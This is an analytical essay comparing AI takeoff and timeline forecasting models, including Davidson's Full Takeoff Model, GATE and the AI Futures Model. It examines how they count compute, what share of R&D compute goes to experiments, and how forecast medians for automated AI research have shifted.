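Dean treated growth in the chip supply as a matter of manufacturing. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model also includes the economy that pays for the chips and AI's effect on it. He introduced the model in January 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, and his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives the details. Takeoff here means the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary changes profitably and within a year.

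*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, which are equations for how inputs combine into output. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines human labour with effective compute, which is used to run AI workers. Output in one period determines the number of chips, the quality of algorithms and the amount of automation in the next. AI that automates some research speeds up the rest, and AI that enlarges the economy leaves more money for chips.

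The size of the largest run comes from this product:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × world spending on compute × share used by the largest run

Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's potential when it could automate about 6% of tasks. World spending on compute would then double every three years, and the largest run's share would rise to a cap. He expected the run to use about 10% of the world's compute within a few years. He described the share as growing about threefold a year, though his continuous growth rate of 72% is closer to twofold. Before any help from automation, effective compute in the largest run would grow about fivefold a year while the share was rising and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. As in Dean's forecast, much of the early growth comes from the largest run's rising share, which must eventually level off.

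Other compute runs AI workers. Those doing software research can use up to about 20% of the world's compute, and others work in hardware research and the wider economy. A forecaster needs the industry total to check that there are enough chips for all the workers, but in Davidson's simulations a shortage rarely delayed automation. Under his central assumptions, the world could run about ten trillion human-level AI systems by the time someone had trained the first one.

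In Davidson's model, software research combines human researchers, AI workers and physical compute for experiments. Experiment compute plays the role that machinery plays elsewhere in the model, so a shortage of it can hold back progress even if AI workers are plentiful. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending produced about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. He expected cumulative spending to grow 25% a year after the wake-up, which would raise software efficiency by about 31% a year before counting AI workers.

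The model has one total for each kind of research and one largest training run, with no separate laboratories. Davidson acknowledged that he had not modelled investors' incentives. The model accounts for duplicated work through a "stepping on toes" parameter, which is the same as the parallelisation penalty λ. He ranked it third among the inputs that affect takeoff speed, behind the compute needed for full automation and the gap in effective compute between 20% and full automation.

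Epoch AI programmed the model and ran it on 10,000 random samples of the inputs, as it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. It also ran a more aggressive version with a lower compute requirement. The dates in the table are for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks.

| Source and setting | Median date | Median takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's report, requirement adapted from Cotra's distribution (median about 10^36 FLOP) | 2043 | 2.9 years |
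| Davidson's report, lower requirement (median about 10^31 FLOP) | 2034 | 1.7 years |
| The model's website | 2045 | 3.6 years |

The takeoff figures apply only to simulations in which full automation arrives before 2100. In the first row, full automation has a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 or 2030 and at least a 10% chance of not arriving by 2100.

Davidson's median of 2043 is about ten years earlier than the date from Cotra's model, even though he set a harder target and required ten times as much compute for it. He attributed about six years of the change to the help that early AI systems give to research and the economy, and only about two to faster growth in spending on the largest run. Starting from an industry total is useful here mainly because it lets the forecaster model that feedback. These results are from 2023, before the updated inputs that Crox used to get 2030.

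### GATE

Epoch AI released the GATE model in March 2025. It uses Davidson's link between training compute and automation, but a single imaginary planner makes every decision, with the aim to maximise the value of the world's present and future consumption. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, AI chips, other capital, hardware research and software research. It also divides the world's effective compute between training and running AI.

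*GATE* represents manufacturing limits with a cost curve, whereas Dean estimates memory and packaging separately. The cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, and the stock of chips loses about 30% of its capacity a year. A final limit, from the heat that computers give off, matters only near 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year.

GATE assumes that all training compute goes into one continuously growing run, and that the remaining compute runs "digital workers". Epoch AI justifies the single run by arguing that budgets grow so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total, and that developers now update their models almost constantly. GATE can also account for test-time compute, because it lets running compute substitute for training compute within limits. In the paper's example, running a model with a hundred times as much compute makes it as capable as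 one trained with ten times as much.

Experiments have no place in the division of compute. Software research enters as dollars:

growth rate of S ∝ (research spending)^λ ÷ S^φ

S is software efficiency, and φ (phi) plays the same role as β in the ideas equation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper and skimmed parts of it, objected that it didn't discuss how much compute goes to research experiments. He thought experiments were at the time using more compute than either training or useful inference. In the earlier example of five laboratories, experiments take 90 of the industry's 200 units of compute. GATE would let the planner use all 200 for training and running AI, nearly twice the 110 that are actually available for those purposes.

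The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, but also for other factors that slow research. Epoch AI suggests lowering it if a user believes that a shortage of human researchers will slow progress. The default for hardware research is 0.14, so doubling the budget raises the rate of progress by only about 10%. A value that low could reflect duplicated work, a shortage of researchers or both, and no other term in the equation separates the two.

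GATE also has an optional "R&D wedge", which represents the benefits of research that go to people who didn't pay for it. If the wedge is 2, the planner chooses its budget as though half of each research dollar were lost, but the simulation applies the true returns to whatever research the planner has paid for. The wedge therefore reduces the amount of research but doesn't account for rival laboratories duplicating each other's work. Epoch AI lists the lack of competing firms among GATE's limitations and says this may distort the pace of progress.

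GATE's output isn't comparable with Davidson's median of 2043. One preset sets the inputs to their median values, but that run produces a single path, and its date need not be the median of all possible dates. Greenblatt also found that the website counted years from the start of the simulation instead of giving calendar years. He considered even its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median expectation.

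### Treating scattered chips as one project

The main objection to an industry total is that its chips don't belong to one project. They are in different buildings, and their owners compete with each other. Forecasters who use totals respond by assigning only a share of the chips to the largest training run and by discounting research done in parallel.

The share works reasonably well if it is chosen carefully. In Dean's projection, the largest run uses 2.4% of the world's chips in early 2025, 5% for the run ending in March 2027 and about 4% after that. Davidson's 10% is twice Dean's highest figure. Effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's model once the share reaches its cap, so halving the share would delay effective compute by about nine months, before counting AI's own help with research. GATE has a bigger problem because it gives the largest run all of the world's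 training compute. In the example of five laboratories, it would put the largest run at 10 units, when the actual figure is 3.

Even a single company may not put all its training compute into one run. Dean's 40% training share implies that OpenAI used about 10^27 FLOP for training in 2024, but he estimates that its largest pre-training run used only 3 × 10^26. Reinforcement learning adds perhaps another 2 × 10^26, which leaves half of the training compute outside that run. In his later projections, all training compute goes into one model. If half still went elsewhere, the leading company would reach each run size about seven months later than he projects.

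A single training run may also face a limit that can't be expressed as a share of the world's chips. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely restrict training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. The corrected version of Cotra's forecast requires a run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP around 2030, which is inside that range. More chips would not remove the delays. Separate runs could still help if transformative AI consisted of many specialised systems, and Davidson wrote that his model fits that picture better than a single general system. But his equations tie automation to the largest run alone.

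The penalty on research is harder to defend because it depends on the industry's total research, regardless of who does it. Suppose the leader in the five-laboratory example uses 30 units of R&D compute and its rivals use 70. A simple estimate of the leader's research input is its own compute plus the part of its rivals' research that spills over. The table shows how that input changes in three situations, before any penalty.

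| Change | Industry total | No spillover | Half spills over | Everything spills over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every laboratory doubles its research | 100 → 200 | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| New rivals add 100 units | 100 → 200 | × 1 | × 1.8 | × 2 |
| The leader takes 30 units from its rivals | 100 → 100 | × 2 | × 1.2 | × 1 |

The industry total changes by exactly the amounts in the last column, so using it as the research input means assuming that everything spills over. Adding a penalty doesn't remove that assumption. With λ at 0.5, using the total gives 1.4 times as much progress whether every laboratory doubles its research or the extra research comes entirely from new rivals. If nothing spilled over, the new rivals would not help the leader.

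When every laboratory grows at the same rate, the spillover makes no difference, and the penalty is good enough. When the leader's share of research changes, the penalty is wrong by an amount that depends on which total the forecaster uses. In Dean's projection, the leading company's share of all the world's chips quadruples in three years. Its share of the chips used by the five frontier developers rises only from about 24% to about 30%, because most of its gain comes from cloud customers and other users who were never doing frontier research. If R&D compute follows the same pattern and half of the research spills over, the leader's input grows about 5% more than the frontier total over those three years. The same calculation with the world total gives an error of about 14%. With no spillover, the error is about 25% for the frontier total and 300% for the world total.

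## Counting experiments and other research compute

Some forecasters avoid errors of this kind by counting the compute that one leading laboratory uses for research. They do this because better software accounts for much of AI progress, and laboratories find it by running experiments. In the corrected version of Cotra's forecast, software provides 46% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Software plays a larger role in the AI Futures Project's model, where it accounts for more than half of the progress towards artificial general intelligence in most simulations.

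Researchers try a change to the training method on a small model, then on larger ones to see whether the benefit lasts, and every trial needs chips. Denain and Wu note that a company at the frontier faces many plausible research directions and has to spend heavily to learn which ones work at scale. A forecast with a fixed software trend, such as Cotra's, implies that software would keep improving even if laboratories had no chips left for trials.

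Laboratories' budgets give some indirect support. Laboratories could put nearly all their development compute into final runs, but they choose not to. If a company spends nine dollars on other development work for every dollar of final training, its managers presumably expect that work to improve their models more than a bigger run would. But this is evidence of what managers believe and doesn't measure what the experiments achieve. Part of the nine dollars also pays for synthetic data and for models the company never releases, which may do little to improve its algorithms.

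### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI based its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute on reports in The Information and The New York Times that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year. OpenAI also recorded $1 billion for research compute, but it was spreading the cost of research over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024, and $5 billion on R&D compute once training is included. The total would be $6 billion if OpenAI spread the cost over three years, and $4 billion if it didn't spread the cost at all.

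To find how much of this went to final runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025. The window starts later than the spending year because companies release models some time after training them. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about the FLOP. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoint of each range gives:

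63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training the other models from their estimated FLOP. It put GPT-4o at 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the video generator Sora Turbo at 10^24 to 10^26. For the reasoning models o1 and o3, it assumed that the extra training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base model. Final runs came to 9.6% of R&D spending, or about $480 million.

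GPT-4.5 therefore accounts for roughly four fifths of the cost of final runs, so an error in that estimate would change the result more than errors in all the others. If the number of chips, the duration and the price were all at the top of their ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, and final runs would still make up only about a quarter of R&D spending.

The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year are projections. Epoch AI checked them against OpenAI's 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion. The company was widely reported to be losing a lot of money, so total compute spending of about $6 billion is plausible.

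### Two companies that published their spending

MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They disclosed their spending on R&D compute in their filings, and most of their models are public, so Denain and Wu could make the same comparison without relying on leaked accounts.

They matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models released in 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models released from October 2024 to September 2025. They then converted each model's training compute into dollars:

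cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations a chip performs in an hour. Denain and Wu assumed that the companies used Nvidia's H800, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 23% utilisation and $2.12 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1.2 million chip-hours and costs $2.6 million. With their most favourable values for utilisation and price, it would cost $1.2 million, and with their least favourable, $5.6 million.

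Because these inputs are uncertain, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values for utilisation, price and any FLOP counts the companies had not disclosed. Each time, they applied the same utilisation and price to all the models. Drawing separate values for each model would have let high and low errors cancel out, making the result look more certain than it is. Under their assumptions for pre-training, utilisation and price alone give a 90% interval from about half to twice the median.

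| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on R&D compute | $5bn | $141m | $216m |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480m | $32m | $27m |
| Other R&D spending per dollar of final runs | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video generator, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low, because the R&D total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its filing covers fees paid to outside compute providers but doesn't separately report spending on its own research hardware.

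Denain and Wu also give two different utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At the geometric midpoints, the same amount of reinforcement learning costs about three times as much under the appendix's range. The difference would matter most for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

All these shares measure spending. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. If utilisation in OpenAI's experiments was half that in its final runs, final runs made up about 18% of its R&D operations. They would reach 50% only if utilisation in experiments was about a ninth of that in final runs.

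Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to test it. The evidence is much stronger that final training runs are a minority of R&D spending, since this holds for companies whose budgets differ by a factor of 35. The data cover only one year for each company, so they don't show whether that share is rising or falling.

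### How the AI Futures Model turns experiments into progress

The AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025, follows a single leading AI project and uses that project's compute and human staff as its main inputs. Its best-known forecast is for the Automated Coder, an AI system that could replace the project's entire coding staff. This is a much narrower target than transformative AI. A later milestone in the model, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is closer to transformative AI because it requires AI to be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

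The model starts with coding labour, which human programmers and AI agents provide together. As the project's AI becomes more capable, the share of coding tasks it can do rises along an S-shaped curve. METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, describes the curve in its research note on a rival model, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). By default the curve levels off at 105%, so AI does all the coding once it is capable enough.

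Coding labour and experiment compute then determine how many experiments the project completes. Faster coding helps less and less once the chips are in use. Even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by only a finite factor, for which the modellers' 90% interval is 2 to 201. Running the AI coders also takes compute, and the definition of an Automated Coder allows the project to use 5% of its compute supply for this.

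How much the experiments are worth depends on research taste. This is the skill of choosing a research direction, picking the right experiments and learning from the results. Two projects with the same chips and the same programmers can progress at different rates if one of them chooses better experiments. In simplified form, the rest of the model is:

research effort = experiments completed × research taste

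growth rate of A ∝ research effort ÷ A^β

effective compute = A × C

The middle line is the ideas equation, with research effort in place of E^λ. Suppose AI agents let the project complete 1.5 times as many experiments, and better taste makes each one worth 1.2 times as much. Research effort is then 1.8 times as high, and software efficiency at first grows 1.8 times as fast. If nothing else changed and β were 1, growth would return to its old rate once A had risen 1.8-fold. But higher effective compute produces better AI, which does more of the coding and has better taste, so research effort rises again.

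The modellers still need to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. They originally extrapolated how time horizon grows with effective compute and guessed what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. The guess is a weak point because it is unclear whether any particular time horizon would be enough.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a laboratory's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, estimated the uplift at 2 in August 2026 and expected an Automated Coder to raise it to 20. He assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated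 Coder in May 2028.

That short calculation doesn't include compute. In the full model, the current uplift and its growth rate only set the requirement, and the date still depends on how fast training compute and research effort grow. The August version also simulates the leading model's training run, because a better algorithm doesn't make AI more capable until a laboratory trains a model with it. So a project with excellent experiments can still be held up by the size and timing of its next large run.

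Including experiment compute delayed the AI Futures Project's forecast by about one year. The project's earlier model, for the *AI 2027* scenario, treated labour as the only input to software progress. With median settings, it predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat more demanding, in January 2027. The new model predicted December 2031. Of the remaining delay, about two years came from diminishing returns to research and a smaller benefit from early AI systems, about one year from slower growth in the modelled AI project's compute and staff, and about one year from other changes to the settings.

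### One project's experiments

The importance of experiment compute in the AI Futures Model depends on a setting for how much research would slow if the project had only a tenth as much of it. If research would be five times slower, and the relationship were a simple power law, progress would be proportional to experiment compute raised to the power 0.7, so doubling the compute would give 1.6 times the progress. If research would be only three times slower, the power would be about 0.5 and doubling would give 1.4 times the progress. When nothing else changes, this power plays the same role as λ in the ideas equation.

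In the model, the effect also depends on how much coding labour the project has, since compute matters more when coding is fast. The setting for a tenfold cut is one of several that can lengthen the time between an Automated Coder and superintelligence to more than six and a half years. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

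The model has no separate input for other companies' research. But it was fitted to past growth in software efficiency, and the leading project probably owed some of that growth to ideas from rivals and universities. The fit therefore includes their contribution without measuring it. This approach works if rivals' research grows at about the same rate as the leader's. If rivals' research grew much faster, the model would not account for the extra ideas, and if the leader stopped learning from rivals, the model would predict too much progress. Kokotajlo expects the leading company to have a smaller lead than the fictional company in *AI 2027*, so rivals' research is likely to remain relevant.

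METR's simpler model also uses both labour and compute as inputs to research. It raises each to a fixed power and multiplies the results, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. This function assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, which may not be true in practice. The AI Futures Model limits how much extra labour can help. In METR's model, AI never automates all research. When AI can do 90% of the tasks almost instantly, the remaining 10% limit the speed-up of labour to tenfold, and at 99% the limit is a hundredfold. The model predicts 99% automation in about 2032. It took about 15 hours to build and write up, and METR warns that some of its assumptions could change.

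### The medians

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was 2030. Eli Lifland's was mid-2032, although the model with his settings gave late 2030. He added the extra time for mistakes in the model and for possible shortages of data. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's forward by a similar amount. The August update was the last to give medians for all three forecasters:

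| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies deliberately slowing it down. Kokotajlo was encouraged that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates with his settings. But the three measures are only partly independent, because they feed into the same model of compute and research. In the fuller discussion published by the AI Futures Project, Halstead noted that no one had updated the model's compute inputs since December, and that he now expected more spending on AI hardware than he had then.

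Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in response to a METR report on Anthropic. The update did not focus on the Automated Coder. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 if no one substantially slowed development. They also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In their model, an Automated Coder comes before a Superhuman AI Researcher, so Lifland's and Halstead's August medians for the Automated Coder are out of date.

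Four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

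They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because this ruled out many of the fastest paths. A simpler extrapolation gave July or September 2027. The team could not establish why the model had been wrong.

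Experiment compute could be part of the explanation. If Anthropic's research sped up much more than its supply of chips did, the model may have overweighted chips, or AI may have become better at choosing experiments than the modellers expected. Outsiders can't tell which. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic co-founder called the redacted evidence proprietary and said it could help competitors.

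Other observers accept that progress has sped up but draw weaker conclusions. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He points to data from OpenAI and Google on their own work, where AI handles much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and says the gap grew between June and October. If he is right, the main error is in inferring real-world performance from test results, and the model would give the wrong date even if it handled experiment compute perfectly.

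### Using total R&D compute instead

This method depends on a number that almost no one publishes. OpenAI's total comes from leaked figures, Epoch AI had to guess an accounting period, and Anthropic withheld the evidence that might have shown how much its experiments matter. Denain and Wu hope to learn more if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public, but a filing that gives total spending may not separate experiments from final training runs.

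Forecasters can instead use total R&D compute. Whitfill and colleagues do this in their time-horizon model, assuming that experiments keep a constant share of the total. The share doesn't have to be exactly constant. Suppose that R&D compute grows a hundredfold over several years while final runs go from 10% of it to 20%. Experiments fall from 90% to 80% of the total, so they grow 89-fold, while final runs grow 200-fold. Total R&D compute is therefore a good substitute for experiment compute but a much poorer one for training compute.

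This argument depends on Epoch AI's accounting being roughly right. By Dean's figures for OpenAI in 2024, experiments and synthetic data together made up only about 38% of R&D compute. That share could easily double, and if it did while the total grew 100-fold, experiments would grow 200-fold.

The total also doesn't reflect how much more useful some experiments are than others. A failed job and a trial that leads to a better training method can use the same number of chip-hours. This doesn't affect the forecast if the mix of experiments stays the same, but if laboratories get better at choosing experiments, research input grows faster than compute. For example, if compute triples in a year and the average experiment becomes 10% more valuable, useful research grows 3.3-fold. The AI Futures Model represents this improvement as research taste, but outsiders have even less data on taste than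 on experiment compute.

Spending figures need a further correction because compute gets cheaper. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, a laboratory with a constant budget gets 32% more compute each year. A forecaster who used the budget as the research input would see no growth.

Companies can also move chips from serving users to R&D. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so it could at most double its R&D compute this way, and only if it stopped serving users. A smaller shift is more realistic, and it would increase R&D compute without adding chips to the industry total.

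## Whether the three counts grow at the same rate

If companies moved few chips between research and serving users, and the three counts otherwise grew at the same rate, a forecaster could use whichever count was easiest to measure. For example, if the largest training run always took 1/300 of the operations that the world's AI chips perform in a year, a requirement of 10^29 FLOP for one run would be equivalent to 3 × 10^31 FLOP a year for the world, and supply would meet both in the same year.

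The counts give different dates only when the ratios between them change, but modest differences in growth rates are enough to change those ratios. If the largest run's compute grows fivefold a year and the world's stock of chips grows threefold, the run's share of the world's compute rises about 13-fold in five years.

### Levels at the end of 2025

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The other counts are stocks of chips, so the table converts them into the operations those chips could perform in a year. Each H100-equivalent counts as about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP, assuming Dean's round figure for chip speed and 40% utilisation.

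| Count | Level | Date | A year's operations, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run with a published estimate | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | July 2025 | – |
| OpenAI's R&D compute | 0.9m H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| All compute OpenAI uses | 1.74m | End of 2025 | 2.2 × 10^28 |
| All compute five frontier laboratories use | 6.1m | End of 2025 | 7.7 × 10^28 |
| World's AI chips, operating | 12–16m | End of 2025 | 1.5–2.0 × 10^29 |
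| World's AI chips, delivered | 20m | End of 2025 | 2.5 × 10^29 |

At these rates, all of OpenAI's chips would take about eight days to perform as many operations as the Grok 4 training run, and all the world's operating chips would take about a day. The chips couldn't train a model that way, because they sit in many separate data centres, and chips that serve users usually run well below 40% utilisation. Applying the same rate to every row only puts the rows in the same unit.

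The two world totals differ because chips may be installed months after delivery. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) when they are ready to install, and doesn't subtract retired chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

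There is little evidence on the delay. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it had cut this to weeks. But according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), overheating racks reportedly held up many of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months in early 2025.

### Growth rates

| Count | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
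| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (90% interval 4–6×) | Since 2020 |
| All compute OpenAI uses | 3.7×, then 4.5× | 2024, then 2025 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute | About 3× | 2025 |
| All compute five frontier laboratories use | About 4.2× | 2025 |
| World's AI chips | About 3× | 2025 |
| New AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |

Recent evidence for the growth of training runs is poor, though this figure looks the most precise of the three. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard still gave fivefold growth in November 2026, but the May newsletter put the trend at four- to fivefold and warned that data on closed models were limited after early 2025. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had little more than a comment from Anthropic that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude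 Opus 4 "speculative" because it inferred the figure from the likely size of earlier models. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone completed a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, as continued fivefold growth after Grok 4 would imply.

Training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while if developers train for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Removing that third, on a logarithmic scale, reduces fivefold annual growth to about 2.9-fold, almost the same as the growth in the world's stock of chips in 2025. Epoch AI thinks the trend towards longer runs could end around 2027, and growth in training compute would then slow unless developers used more chips at once.

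OpenAI's growth rate is estimated from the electrical capacity of its data centres, which the company put at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and uses each chip's power draw to convert gigawatts into H100-equivalents. This gives 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

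Epoch AI also tried a second method, dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the price of a chip-hour. It gave nearly the same level for the end of 2025 (1.64 million) but a higher one for the end of 2024 (506,000). Growth in 2025 would then be 3.2-fold instead of 4.5-fold. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its power figures directly. The choice matters here because 3.2-fold growth is barely faster than the world's.

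OpenAI's R&D compute grew more slowly than its total. On Epoch AI's estimates, R&D took $5 billion of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, or 74%, and about half in 2025. Applying those shares to the December stocks gives:

0.74 × 386,000 ≈ 285,000 at the end of 2024

0.5 × 1,743,000 ≈ 870,000 at the end of 2025

That is about 3.1-fold growth. The calculation is rough because it applies a full year's split of spending to the chips OpenAI had in December. The accounting period for research compute is also uncertain. Growth was 3.8-fold if R&D took $4 billion of the same $6.8 billion, and 2.6-fold if it took $6 billion. All three results are below the 4.5-fold growth of OpenAI's total, so a forecaster who used that total to measure research input would have overstated its growth in 2025. On the central figure of 3.1-fold, the world total would have been a better guide.

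The growth rate of the world's stock of computing capacity is falling towards that of sales. Sales of new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the delivered stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 13 million of them were new. Selling 2.5 times as many in 2026 would increase the stock 2.7-fold, to about 53 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, close to this projection.

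The leading laboratories have kept increasing their compute spending faster than that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

It is harder than usual to estimate how much compute spending buys in 2026. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so triple the spending would buy about 3.9 times the compute. But the May newsletter also reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in 2026, and at those prices triple the spending would buy only 2.3 times as much. OpenAI rents mostly on long contracts, so the true figure is probably between the two.

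### Laboratories' shares of the world's compute

Epoch AI's May estimate of each laboratory's share used different evidence for each company. OpenAI's figure was based on its disclosed power capacity. Anthropic's was based on the 1.4 gigawatts of capacity attributed to it in an internal OpenAI memo, and on the roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents in a data centre campus that Amazon had built for it in Indiana. xAI's came mainly from its two large sites in Memphis. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI guessed that their frontier laboratories used about half of those.

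It concluded that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. The five laboratories together probably had less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and uses such as content recommendation, video generation and robotics.

In September, Epoch AI published a median estimate for each laboratory, and its documentation also gives estimates for the end of 2024. The shares below are the 2025 medians divided by the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

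| Laboratory | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth | Share of operating chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5× | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8× | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7× | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0× | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0× | 4–5% |
| Sum of medians | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | 4.2× | 38–51% |

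With the longer installation delay, the five laboratories come out slightly above half. The growth rates for DeepMind and Meta deserve little weight, because Epoch AI had to guess how each parent company divided its chips in both years. It calls its guess for DeepMind in 2024 "fairly unprincipled", and its interval for DeepMind's compute that year runs from 214,000 to 775,000. It is also unclear which chips to count as a laboratory's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control, and including those could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter.

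The shares have changed since then. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 site, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal raises Anthropic's share but leaves the total for the five frontier laboratories unchanged, because the compute comes from another of the five.

### How long a share can keep rising

Epoch AI illustrates the limit with two leading companies that have 20% of the world's compute between them. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third:

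share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

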